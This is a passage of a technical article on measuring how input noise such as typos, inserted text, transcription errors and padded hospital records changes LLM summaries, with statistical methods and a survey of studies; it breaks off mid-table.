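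The prompt can also change without the tester's knowledge. Some services add the current date to the model's instructions, and *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that outputs were identical across runs when the date stayed fixed. If a tester runs all the clean texts on Monday and all the noisy ones on Tuesday, the effect of the noise can't be separated from the effects of date and server load. Alternating clean and noisy runs avoids this.

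### The rerun baseline

To separate the effect of noise from run-to-run variation, a tester has the model summarize the clean text several times and measures how similar those summaries are to one another. This is the rerun baseline. The effect of the noise is then

gap = mean clean-to-clean similarity − mean clean-to-noisy similarity

Suppose repeated summaries of a clean text have a mean ROUGE-L of 0.62 with one another, and summaries of the clean text have a mean of 0.58 with summaries of the noisy version. The second score falls 0.42 short of 1, but the noise accounts for only 0.04 of that, because 0.38 occurs without any noise. A tester who hadn't measured the clean baseline might attribute the whole 0.42 to the noise.

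The baseline can also change which of two models looks more robust:

| | Clean-to-clean | Clean-to-noisy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Model B's summaries stay more similar than model A's under noise, but only because they vary less without it. The noise affects model B's summaries more than model A's.

Yes-or-no outputs also vary when no noise is added. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 twice decided which of 1,131 records to keep for a literature review. It kept similar numbers, 493 the first time and 509 the second, but made different decisions on 94 records, or 8.3%. If the second run's input had contained typos, a tester without a baseline could have blamed them for all 94 changes.

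The gap between outputs depends on the temperature. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) ran two older models repeatedly on identical prompts and on reworded ones, and compared the outputs by Jaccard similarity. This is the number of different words that two outputs share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Model | Temperature | Identical prompts | Reworded prompts | Gap |
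|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0.893 | 0.632 | 0.261 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7 | 0.518 | 0.440 | 0.078 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.966 | 0.789 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.471 | 0.403 | 0.068 |

At temperature zero, the gap was about three times as large, but rewording did not necessarily do more harm there. When two words are almost tied, a slight shift in their probabilities can make a temperature-zero model switch from one to the other every time, while a model that samples will choose each about as often as before. Testers should therefore compare models at the same temperature, preferably the one their users will get. Nicholson's figures are only a rough guide to noise tests, because the changes were rewordings instead of typos and the reworded outputs were compared with each other, not with outputs from the clean text.

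### How much repeated summaries vary

In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much summaries vary from run to run. They used three small models with 3 or 4 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Each model summarized 32 news stories, 32 medical articles and 32 Indian Supreme Court cases 100 times each, with the same instructions and default settings, which produced 28,800 summaries across the three models.

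The researchers scored every summary with BERTScore against a reference summary and with AlignScore against the source document. For each document, they then computed a stability coefficient:

stability coefficient = 1 − (highest score − lowest score)

If a document's 100 summaries have BERTScores from 0.41 to 0.71, as one news story's did with Llama, the coefficient is 0.70. A model's coefficient for a whole set of documents is the lowest one for any document in the set:

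| Model | BERTScore, news | BERTScore, medical | BERTScore, legal | AlignScore, news | AlignScore, medical | AlignScore, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.003 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.010 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Gemma was the most stable in most columns. The AlignScore figures for news are close to zero, so for at least one story, each model wrote one summary that scored near 0 and another near 1. Some of this gap may come from AlignScore itself, since Mujahid and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone could lower the score considerably.

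These coefficients describe the worst case. Each depends on only two of 3,200 summaries, so a single failed summary can determine it. On medical articles, the overall spread of BERTScores relative to the mean was similar for Qwen and Gemma (0.088 and 0.077), although Qwen's coefficient was far worse (0.39 against 0.80). The coefficient can fall but not rise as runs are added, so a figure based on 100 summaries is not comparable with one based on ten.

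Two quite different summaries can count as perfectly stable, because the coefficient compares their scores, not their texts. The earlier town council summaries, one about the bridge and one about the parking fee, would have a coefficient of 1 on word overlap. A model whose summaries are all equally bad also gets a high coefficient. On one news story, Llama had the best AlignScore coefficient of the three models, but half of its summaries scored below 0.01.

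A measure can vary little because it is barely sensitive to the differences between summaries. Bhatnagar and colleagues' conclusion that BERTScore is the most trustworthy measure is therefore doubtful, since they base it on the score's small variation.

The researchers also compared the summaries with each other, using the cosine similarity of text vectors, which gives the rerun baseline that a noise test needs. On one news story, the mean similarity was 0.82 for Gemma, 0.74 for Qwen and 0.66 for Llama. If summaries of the clean and noisy versions of that story had a similarity of 0.70, that would be well below Gemma's baseline but above Llama's.

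The similarity between runs also depends on the type of task. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 44 questions about the same research paper eight times. The mean similarity between runs was 0.66 overall and 0.75 for purely descriptive questions, such as what data the researchers used. Testers should therefore measure the baseline on the same documents and instructions they use in the noise test.

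### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

A gap of 0.04 could be due to chance variation in the summaries the model wrote. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) propose a four-step method for checking this, called distribution-based perturbation analysis, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*.

The tester has the model produce k outputs from the clean input and k from the noisy one, then computes two sets of similarities. The set P₀ contains the similarity of every pair of clean-input outputs, which makes k(k − 1)/2 scores. The set P₁ contains the similarity of every clean-input output to every noisy-input output, which makes k² scores. With ten outputs per condition, P₀ has 45 scores and P₁ has 100. Rauba and colleagues use the cosine similarity of text vectors, but the method works with any similarity score.

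Third, the tester measures how far apart the two sets are. The researchers mainly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P₀, P₁) = ½ KL(P₀, M) + ½ KL(P₁, M)

KL(P, M) = sum of p × log(p / m)

Here p is the share of scores in P that fall within a given range, such as 0.60 to 0.62, and m is the average of the shares for P₀ and P₁. The sum covers all the ranges. The result is the effect size, which is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and grows as they overlap less. It reflects changes in the spread of the scores as well as in their average, but it has no sign, so the tester also needs the two averages to see whether similarity went up or down.

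Fourth, the tester runs a permutation test. If the noise has no effect, the labels "clean" and "noisy" are arbitrary, and any other way of dividing the 2k outputs into two equal groups would be just as likely to give a large effect. A program therefore puts all the outputs together, divides them at random, treats one group as clean and the other as noisy, and computes the effect size again. It repeats this B times. The p-value is

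p = (1 + number of random divisions with an effect at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B)

A small p-value, usually one below 0.05, means the observed effect would be unusual if the noise did nothing. The shuffling needs no further outputs from the model, and generating outputs normally takes more computation than any other part of the test.

### A test with six summaries

The following invented example has three clean summaries (C1 to C3) and three noisy-input summaries (N1 to N3). The table gives the ROUGE-L score for each pair.

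| | C2 | C3 | N1 | N2 | N3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| **C2** | | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| **C3** | | | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| **N1** | | | | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| **N2** | | | | | 0.54 |

The three clean-to-clean scores average 0.62, and the nine clean-to-noisy scores average 0.58. With so few scores, the simplest measure of the effect is the difference between the averages, 0.04.

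There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six summaries to label "clean", so a program can try them all. If it labels C1, C2 and N1 as clean, the similarity within that group averages 0.607 and the similarity to the other three averages 0.579, a difference of 0.028. Apart from the real division, none gives a difference as large as 0.04, so the real division is the most extreme of the 20 and the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

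Six summaries, three per condition, can be divided in only 20 ways, so the test's p-value can never fall below 0.05, however much damage the noise does. Random shuffling does not solve the problem, because about one shuffle in 20 reproduces the real division. Four outputs per condition allow 70 divisions and a minimum p-value of 0.014, and five allow 252 and a minimum of 0.004.

Shuffling the 12 similarity scores directly would make the same six summaries appear to provide much stronger evidence. There are 220 ways to choose which three scores count as clean-to-clean, and the real choice again gives the largest difference, so the p-value would be 1/220, or about 0.005.

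That result would be wrong because the scores are not independent. Each clean summary contributes to five of the 12 scores, and each noisy-input summary contributes to three, so one odd summary lowers several scores at once. Shuffling the scores treats them as separate pieces of evidence, although the model wrote only six summaries. Shuffling the outputs keeps each summary's scores together. Statisticians call outputs exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. When the noise has no effect, the outputs are exchangeable, but the similarity scores are not.

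### Effect size and significance

Statistical significance depends on both the number of outputs and the size of the effect. With enough outputs, even a trivial change becomes significant, so a tester needs to know the effect size and the number of outputs.

Rauba and colleagues tested how models' answers to a health question changed when the prompt began with an instruction to act as, for example, a doctor, a comedian or a child. With one distance measure, the doctor instruction had an effect of 0.01 and the child instruction had an effect of 0.14. Both effects were significant at the 0.001 level, although the second was 14 times as large.

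A Jensen–Shannon effect size is hard to interpret without a p-value, because random variation alone pushes it above zero. GPT-4's effect of 0.22 for the doctor instruction was not significant. Among the nine models in that experiment, an effect of 0.24 was significant while one of 0.28 was not.

Whether an effect is significant can also depend on the measure. The doctor instruction had a significant effect with three of the six distance measures. With ROUGE-1 in place of the text vectors, five of the eight instructions had a significant effect, but with ROUGE-L only one did. A tester should therefore choose the measures before seeing the results.

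### From one document to many

The test so far covers one document, but drawing a conclusion about a model requires many. The tester should make paired comparisons, in which each document's noisy-input summaries are compared with the clean summaries of the same document. Suppose the clean-to-clean similarity is 0.80 for a short report of a vote and 0.45 for a long feature article, and the noisy-to-clean similarities are 0.76 and 0.41. Both gaps are 0.04, which is easy to miss next to the difference of 0.35 between the documents. Computing the gap for each document before combining the results removes that difference.

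A program can compute a single p-value for all the documents by shuffling the labels within each document and averaging the gaps each time. Even with three outputs per condition, ten documents allow 20¹⁰ combinations, so the lower limit of 0.05 no longer applies.

A confidence interval shows how precisely the test has measured the average gap. The bootstrap is one way to compute it. A program randomly draws a new set of documents from the original set, allowing repeats, and computes the average gap. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Bhatnagar and colleagues used 10,000 such draws of 32 documents to estimate how much the scores varied.

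The program must sample documents, not pairs of summaries. A hundred summaries of one article make 4,950 pairs, but those pairs only show how the model handles that article. If the gap averages 0.04 across 32 documents, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.075. With 128 documents, it narrows to about 0.023 to 0.057.

Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, show how a paired test can still mislead. They asked both models 15 questions about bird flu 30 times each, and then 30 times in each of five reworded forms. They called similarity between answers to the same wording repeatability and similarity between answers to different wordings reproducibility, following *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*. Both were high, with means from 0.93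 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for GPT-5, reproducibility was significantly higher (p = 0.0003), which, taken at face value, would mean that rewording a question made the answers more alike.

This is probably because the two figures measure different things. The researchers measured repeatability by comparing individual answers, but for reproducibility they averaged the vectors of the 30 answers to each rewording and compared the averages. Averaging cancels out most of the run-to-run variation. If individual answers have a cosine similarity of 0.90 and rewording has no effect, the averages of 30 answers will have a similarity of about 0.996. In a noise test, both sides of the comparison should therefore be individual outputs.

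### Testing several kinds of noise

Testing more perturbations raises the chance of a false alarm. If none of eight perturbations has any effect and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

The Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues recommend as a default, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so eight perturbations lower it from 0.05 to 0.00625. A test on a single document needs at least five outputs per condition to reach this threshold. If the program uses random shuffles, it also needs at least 159 of them. Dalla Pria and colleagues use the less strict Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next smallest with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

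The experiment with role instructions tested eight instructions on nine models, and 18 of the 72 tests were significant at the 0.05 level. If no instruction had any effect, about 3.6 would be significant by chance. Most of the 18 results are therefore probably real, but the uncorrected p-values do not show which ones.

### When the result is not significant

A non-significant result means only that the test detected no shift in the chosen similarity measure. The tester may have used too few outputs or documents, or the measure may barely respond to the change, for example when a summary loses the word "not". *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (2026), which compares summaries of medical guidance, cautions that its non-significant results are not evidence that the summaries were equivalent.

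Rauba and colleagues tested eight role instructions in prompts of different lengths. Several had a significant effect in shorter prompts, but none did at 800 or 900 tokens. The instructions may have had less influence in long prompts, or the test may have been too weak to detect their effect.

A tester can distinguish these explanations by including a change that should alter the output. Rauba and colleagues did this with descriptions of patients, changing details that should affect the medical advice, such as cholesterol, and details that should not, such as the patient's name. In a summarization test, the tester could delete the paragraph that contains the main finding. If the test doesn't detect that deletion, then not detecting typos is only weak evidence that typos have no effect.

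The confidence interval also helps the tester distinguish a small effect from an uncertain one. Suppose the tester decides in advance that a gap below 0.05 is too small to matter. An interval from −0.01 to 0.02 is then evidence that the noise had little effect on this measure. An interval from −0.06 to 0.12 is not significant either, but it doesn't rule out a large effect, so the tester would need more documents.

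## How much does input noise change the summaries models write?

Input noise made the summaries written by models from around 2020 much worse, and it seems to harm those written by recent models much less. But the newer studies also use different noise and scores, and some of their effects look small only because the score doesn't measure what the summary has lost.

### Inserted text in older models

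The results in this part come from an older model. Krishna and colleagues tested PEGASUS, a summarization model from 2020, in versions with 50, 200 and 500 million parameters. Even small models today usually have several billion. The researchers inserted code, emojis, web addresses and random sentences into documents from four collections: BBC news stories with one-sentence summaries (XSum), longer news articles (CNN/DailyMail), chats (SAMSum) and Reddit posts. For each collection, they used models with extra training on documents of that kind. They kept only documents that would still fit the model's length limit after doubling in length, so that the noise could not push out any of the original text.

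Scores fell almost steadily as the noise fraction rose from 5% to 50%. The table shows how many ROUGE-1 points, on a scale of 100, were lost when half of the text was noise. Each cell lists the loss for the smallest model, then the largest.

| Documents | Code | Emojis | Web addresses | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news stories | 11.8 / 1.4 | 11.6 / 1.1 | 6.9 / 1.6 | 11.0 / 6.3 |
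| Longer news articles | 7.8 / 4.0 | 0.5 / 0.3 | 2.3 / 1.3 | 1.9 / 1.4 |
| Chats | 5.8 / 3.3 | 1.3 / 0.2 | 4.1 / 3.0 | 10.8 / 11.3 |
| Reddit posts | 6.1 / 7.1 | 3.8 / 4.9 | 3.0 / 2.9 | 2.9 / 6.0 |

The largest drop was 11.8 points from a score of 43.4 on clean text, or more than a quarter. The kind of document mattered as much as the kind of noise. Adding random sentences lowered scores by about 11 points for chats but by less than 2 for the longer news articles, perhaps because a stray sentence in a chat looks like one more message.

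Krishna and colleagues conclude that making models larger may not make them robust, though their results somewhat favor larger models. The largest model lost less than the smallest in 12 of the 16 combinations, and it lost 3.5 points on average, compared with 5.7 for the smallest. On Reddit posts, however, the largest model lost more with three of the four kinds of noise. Each figure comes from a single run with one random set of insertions, so the small differences mean little.

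An average loss of a few points can include some complete failures. When code made up half of each BBC story, the middle-sized model responded to 145 stories with a single full stop, which it had done for only one clean story. For another 108 it wrote only "A chronology of key events:", and for 62 it wrote "All images are copyrighted.", the reference summary of 39 articles in its training data. Krishna and colleagues suggest that noise can cause a model to produce sentences that were common in its training data.

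Other summaries became vague. A model's summary of a clean story about the British economy said that industrial and construction activity had slowed in February. When web addresses were inserted into the story, the summary mentioned "some of the highlights from the latest economic data" without including any.

PEGASUS's encoder turns each token of the document into a vector that depends on the tokens around it, and its decoder uses those vectors to write the summary. Noise can interfere with the encoder by distorting the vectors of nearby clean tokens, which the researchers call corruption, or with the decoder by drawing its attention to the vectors of the noise itself, which they call distraction.

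To separate the two causes, they let the encoder process the noisy document, deleted the vectors that belonged to the noise, and had the decoder write from the rest. Any loss that persisted had to come from corruption of the remaining vectors. In most cases the scores partly recovered, so both causes contributed. Scores did not recover on the longer news articles, and they fell further on Reddit posts with web addresses or random sentences. Many current models, including the Llama family, have no separate encoder, so this result does not directly apply to them.

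Krishna and colleagues also tried to remove the noise before summarizing. They averaged the encoder's vectors over each sentence, giving one vector z, and computed

score = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

Here μ is the average vector of sentences from the model's own kind of document, and Σ describes how those vectors vary. The symbols with a zero are the same quantities for sentences from a broad collection of web pages. Each half of the formula is a squared distance that gives less weight to directions in which the sentences vary a lot. A high score means that a sentence is more like general web text than like the model's own kind of document. The filter removed every sentence that scored higher than 99% of the clean sentences.

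Filtering recovered more than half of the loss in 9 of the 16 combinations of documents and noise. At best, it recovered 11.2 of the 11.6 points that the smallest model had lost when emojis were added to BBC stories. But when the noise was code in the longer news articles, filtering lowered the scores of the two smaller models further, because it also removed useful sentences. If less than about 70% of what a filter removed was noise, the summaries usually got worse, even when the filter had removed nearly all the noise.

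### Misspellings and swapped words

Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, tested models built on BART, a model from the same generation as PEGASUS. They replaced some words in short news texts from Gigaword with misspellings that people had made. Two existing models did clearly worse on all four measures.

A single typo could introduce factual errors into a summary. One text described an "unprecedented conference" of European and Mediterranean ministers. When "conference" was misspelt as "confecence", the model left the conference out of its summary and placed the meeting in Greece, which the text does not mention. In a heavily misspelt report about a stampede at a Zambian stadium, "death" had become "dieth", and a model wrote that soccer fans had been injured. A loss of a few ROUGE points understates how serious these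 errors are.

Chen and colleagues also wrote a program that finds the word a model relies on most and swaps it for the similar word likely to do the most harm. Changing one word in texts of about 70 words lowered one model's ROUGE-1 score by 4.0 points. In articles of about 700 words, changing 5% of the tokens lowered another model's score by 7.3 points, averaged over three versions of ROUGE. These are worst cases, since ordinary noise isn't aimed at the words a model relies on most. Some swaps also changed the meaning of the text, such as "wildfire" to "bonfire" and "government" to "party".

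The researchers' own model, which they had trained on misspelt and attacked texts, lost the least. This shows that training on a kind of noise can help against it, but is weaker evidence about noise that the training did not include.

### Paraphrased key sentences

In *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Dolly 2, all general-purpose models from 2023. They paraphrased parts of each article instead of adding noise, but the design is the same as in a noise test. For each sentence of the reference summary, a program found the article sentence with the most similar words, and Llama 2 reworded that sentence. The rest of the article was unchanged.

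Adding noise to CNN/DailyMail articles lowered ROUGE-1 by about 7% for Mistral and Llama 2, 9% for GPT-3.5 and 14% for Dolly. ROUGE-2 fell by 21% to 32%. BERTScore fell by 6% for Dolly and by less than 1% for the other models. When the researchers gave the models the same articles twice, the average ROUGE-1 changed by less than 0.6% in 14 of 16 cases, so run-to-run variation explains little of the loss.

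It is less clear that the summaries got worse. The program had chosen the key sentences because they shared words with the reference, and the rewording removed many of those words. A summary that follows the article's new wording will match the reference less closely even if it reports the same facts. Two other checks had mixed results, which also leave this unclear. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the summaries of reworded articles higher on average in 8 of 16 comparisons and lower in the other 8, although nearly all its averages were above 4 out of 5, which left little room for differences. Student raters found these summaries less relevant in 5 of 8 comparisons and more relevant in 3.

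Model updates may also have affected GPT-3.5's own results. On BBC stories, its ROUGE-1 score rose by 16% after the paraphrasing. But the researchers had collected its summaries of the original stories in September 2023 and those of the paraphrased stories in December, and OpenAI updated the model regularly. In a smaller run at temperature zero, the score fell by 3% instead.

The paraphrases also didn't always keep the meaning. An 18-year-old Reddit user described something that had happened five years earlier, but in Llama 2's version the user was 18 when it happened. A paraphrase of a news story changed a "dirt-covered and emaciated" dog to a badly injured one.

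The study is still useful for comparing older and newer models, because Askari and colleagues ran BART and PEGASUS on the same material as Llama 2. Llama 2 was more robust, but not by a wide margin. On CNN/DailyMail, the older models lost 13% and 14% of their ROUGE-1 scores, about twice as much as Llama 2. On Reddit posts they lost 5% and 9%, compared with 3% for Llama 2. On the other two collections, the losses were about the same.

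### Summaries of machine transcripts

Speech recognition errors are a natural source of noisy text. For *Afrispeech-Dialog*, Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues (2025) recorded conversations in English between speakers with African accents, including 20 simulated medical consultations. Nine language models summarized each consultation twice, once from a human transcript and once from a transcript by Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Whisper's word error rate on the consultations was 24%.

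The researchers used BERTScore to compare each summary with an expert's. They also had OpenAI's o1 judge whether the summary included the important symptoms, diagnosis and treatment, whether it invented anything, and whether it was clear. For both versions, o1 looked for the details in the human transcript.

| Model | BERTScore, human transcript | BERTScore, machine transcript | Judge, human transcript | Judge, machine transcript |
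|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88.39 | 88.50 | 73.53 | 69.42 |
| GPT-4o | 91.34 | 90.94 | 72.94 | 70.98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.87 | 90.81 | 69.41 | 64.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.44 | 86.44 | 69.41 | 62.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.60 | 87.09 | 65.10 | 63.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.00 | 85.48 | 71.37 | 71.57 |
| Med42 8B | 90.56 | 91.34 | 67.45 | 65.29 |
| Phi-3 mini | 88.05 | 89.66 | 57.45 | 60.39 |
| Meditron3 8B | 89.83 | 90.40 | 60.20 | 59.61 |

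With transcription errors in the input, the judge score fell for seven of the nine models and rose for Gemma 2 and Phi-3. BERTScore rose for six models. Llama 3.1's judge score fell by 7 points, while its BERTScore did not change. A tester who had only BERTScore would conclude that the errors did no harm, or even helped slightly.

The judge's scores are probably more reliable here than BERTScore. For the human-transcript summaries, they correlated at 0.82 with clinicians' scores. The expert summaries were a doubtful standard for BERTScore because clinicians, rating without knowing who wrote each summary, scored them below the summaries of five of the models. But 20 consultations is a very small sample. The judge score fell by only 2.1 points on average, and Phi-3's gain of 2.9 points suggests how much a score can move by chance, since errors in a transcript are unlikely to improve a summary.

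*SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test with two sources of error, machine transcription and machine translation. GPT-4o wrote 200-word English summaries of telephone conversations in Arabic, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish. It worked from a human translation, a machine translation of the human transcript, or a machine translation of a machine transcript.

SAUCE, the researchers' scoring program, rates each summary separately for faithfulness and coverage. For faithfulness, GPT-4o breaks the summary into single facts, and an entailment model checks whether the human translation supports each one. For coverage, GPT-4o lists the 20 most important facts in the conversation. It does this five times because its choices vary. The entailment model then checks what share of all the listed facts the summary contains.

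| Language | Word error rate | Faithfulness, human translation | Faithfulness, both machine steps | Coverage, human translation | Coverage, machine translation only | Coverage, both machine steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 50% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Mandarin | 34% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Russian | 34% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Spanish | 23% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

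Faithfulness hardly changed, while coverage fell by 13% in Mandarin, 27% in Russian, 30% in Spanish and 40% in Arabic. Sung and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o writes in more general terms when the text is garbled, which keeps the summary accurate but drops the details. In one Spanish conversation, two people talk about a relative's illness, a postponed operation and work on a house. GPT-4o's summary of the human translation named health, family and home renovations as the topics. Its summary of the noisiest version opened with "various personal and familial updates", and coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.20.

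In the same example, the summaries lost more accuracy than the faithfulness scores reflect. In the human translation, Ernesto has bought a car, and Carlos drove one of the speakers to a visit and was given nothing there. The summary of the noisiest version scored 0.84 for faithfulness even though it has Ernesto planning to buy a car and Carlos showing a lack of interest.

The entailment model may be too lenient. Sung and colleagues tested it on human-labelled statements about whole conversations. At the threshold they chose, it accepted about 60% of the statements labelled as unsupported, although they found some of the labels questionable. G-Eval, which prompts an LLM to grade summaries, gave a less reassuring result. Its grade for factual consistency fell from 0.88 to 0.62 in Arabic and by 0.15 to 0.25 in the other languages. So GPT-4o probably wrote vaguer summaries and made more mistakes.

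Scores from two other programs in the study barely changed. SummaC gave the Spanish summaries slightly higher scores when they came from the noisiest text. The score from FENICE, which checks individual claims against the source, changed by only 0.005 on those summaries. Neither program checks for facts that a summary leaves out.

### Padded hospital records

The most recent models in these studies summarized hospital records, which tend to accumulate repeated text. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) added padding to the records of 300 hospital admissions. Seven models, most of them from 2026, then wrote the part of the discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay, and the researchers compared the results with the clinician's version.

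The three kinds of padding had the same length and went in the same places: template text with no facts about the patient, text copied from earlier notes, and new summaries of those notes written by the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Padding made up between 5% and 50% of the final record.

Template text and copied text made little difference, even when they filled half the record. At 25% padding, machine-written notes lowered ROUGE-L by 0.66 to 1.13 points compared with copied text, and the score fell in all seven models. To test whether the machine's style caused this drop, Liu and colleagues had Qwen reword the copied notes without changing their content. The rewording changed ROUGE-L by no more than 0.07 points, so the drop came from the content of the machine-written notes.

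With Gemma-4-26B, the model studied most closely, adding 25% machine-written padding to the input added about four claims to each summary. The share of claims the clinician's version supported fell by 3.7 percentage points, but the share it contradicted stayed about the same. The model was mostly adding details the clinician had left out. At 50% padding, an LLM judge rated the summaries 0.37 points less accurate on a scale from 1 to 5.

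These effects are real but small, about half as large as the run-to-run variation of a single summary. The researchers could detect them only because they averaged over hundreds of admissions. With ten records, they would very likely have missed the effects.

A second experiment changed the facts in the record. Qwen reworded one passage and added a diagnosis to it as an unconfirmed possibility. The comparison record had the same rewording but no added diagnosis. A "related" diagnosis often occurs with the patient's main illness, and an "unrelated" one rarely does. The table gives the average change in each score and the share of cases in which only the summary of the record with the added diagnosis mentioned it. ROUGE-L and BERTScore are on a 100-point scale, and the judge's ratings run from 1 to 5.

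| Model and diagnosis | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Judged accuracy | Judged coverage | Diagnosis reached the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, related | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.01 | 24.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B, unrelated | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 16.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B, related | +0.10 | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 31.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, unrelated | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 23.9% |

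None of the four scores changed by a statistically significant amount, yet the planted diagnosis appeared in about one in six to one in three summaries. Even the LLM judge missed the diagnosis when rating the summary as a whole, and detected it only when the researchers asked about it by name.

Whether the models made a mistake is debatable. The altered record did mention the diagnosis, and the models nearly always followed their instructions to keep such possibilities as uncertain as they were in the notes. The summaries correctly reflected the record, so the danger comes from the record itself. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged 14 of the planted diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of those 14 had reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

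The two models with the highest accuracy ratings on the original records included planted diagnoses in their summaries most often, and the model with the lowest rating did so least often. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but a more capable model may well pass on more false information because it overlooks less of the record.

### Robust models and insensitive scores

The studies differ in the age of the models, the change to the input and the scores, and each of these affects the result.

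| Study | Models | Change to the input | What clearly changed | What hardly changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | PEGASUS, 2020 | Inserted text | ROUGE | |
| Chen and colleagues | BART, 2020 | Misspellings, swapped words | ROUGE | |
| Askari and colleagues | Four models, 2023 | Paraphrased key sentences | ROUGE | BERTScore for three models, LLM judge |
| Sanni and colleagues | Nine models, 2023–2024 | Transcription errors | LLM judge for some models | BERTScore for most models |
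| Sung and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2024 | Transcription and translation errors | Coverage, G-Eval | SummaC, FENICE |
| Liu and colleagues, padding | Seven models, mostly 2026 | Machine-written notes | ROUGE-L, supported claims | Contradicted claims |
| Liu and colleagues, diagnoses | Six models, mostly 2026 | One planted diagnosis | Search for that diagnosis | ROUGE-L, BERTScore, LLM judge |

An unchanged score is good evidence of robustness only if the same score changes when something goes wrong. Template text in the hospital records barely changed the scores, while machine-written notes of the same length, in the same places, lowered them, so the models did ignore the templates. Planted diagnoses also left the scores unchanged, but a direct search showed that many summaries had changed, so in that case the scores are not good evidence of robustness.

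The choice of score can also make noise look more harmful than it is. Askari and colleagues found ROUGE losses of 7% or more, but their judge found no consistent loss, so the ROUGE losses probably reflect, in part, a change of wording.

The template result is also the closest to a repeat of the 2022 experiment on recent models. Up to half of the text was irrelevant in both cases, but PEGASUS lost as much as 11.8 ROUGE-1 points, while the 2026 models lost almost nothing. Newer models are therefore probably much better at ignoring plainly irrelevant text. The comparison is loose, because stock phrases are normal in hospital records, unlike lines of Python in BBC news. None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models of 2026, which may do better still.

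Transcription errors remove information as well as adding clutter. If the transcript has lost the name of a drug, even the best possible model can only guess it from context or leave it out. Part of the fall in coverage that Sung and colleagues measured may therefore come from facts that were no longer in the text, and that part doesn't count against GPT-4o. A tester could estimate its size by asking people which important facts they can still recover from the noisy transcript. Only the facts that people recover and the model omits show a lack of robustness.

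## What do tests with checkable answers show?

When a summary changes, it is often hard to decide whether it got worse. Questions with known answers make this easier. A tester asks each question in clean and noisy form, marks both answers and compares the marks:

| Answer to clean question | Answer to noisy question | Effect of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Harmful |
| Wrong | Right | Helpful |
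| Right | Right | Neutral |
| Wrong | Wrong | Neutral, even if the two wrong answers differ |

Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, usually measure accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Noise can make right answers wrong and wrong answers right, and accuracy falls only by the difference. If noise makes 30 right answers wrong and 25 wrong answers right on a 1,000-question test, accuracy falls by 0.5 percentage points, even though 55 answers changed. Some of those answers would also change if the model answered the clean questions twice, so this kind of test needs a rerun baseline too.

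### Typos in five tasks

Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo, their program for imitating keyboard errors, to test 18 models that anyone can download. The models came from three families (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2) and had 1 to 13 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half were instruction-tuned versions of the same models, further trained to follow requests. The five tasks were language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), reading comprehension, knowledge questions, school mathematics and translation. The researchers added typos to the questions and texts but not to the instructions.

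Scores fell in all three families and fell further as the typo rate rose. The table shows how much of their clean score the instruction-tuned models lost with one typo per ten words, averaged over tasks and languages.

| Family | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
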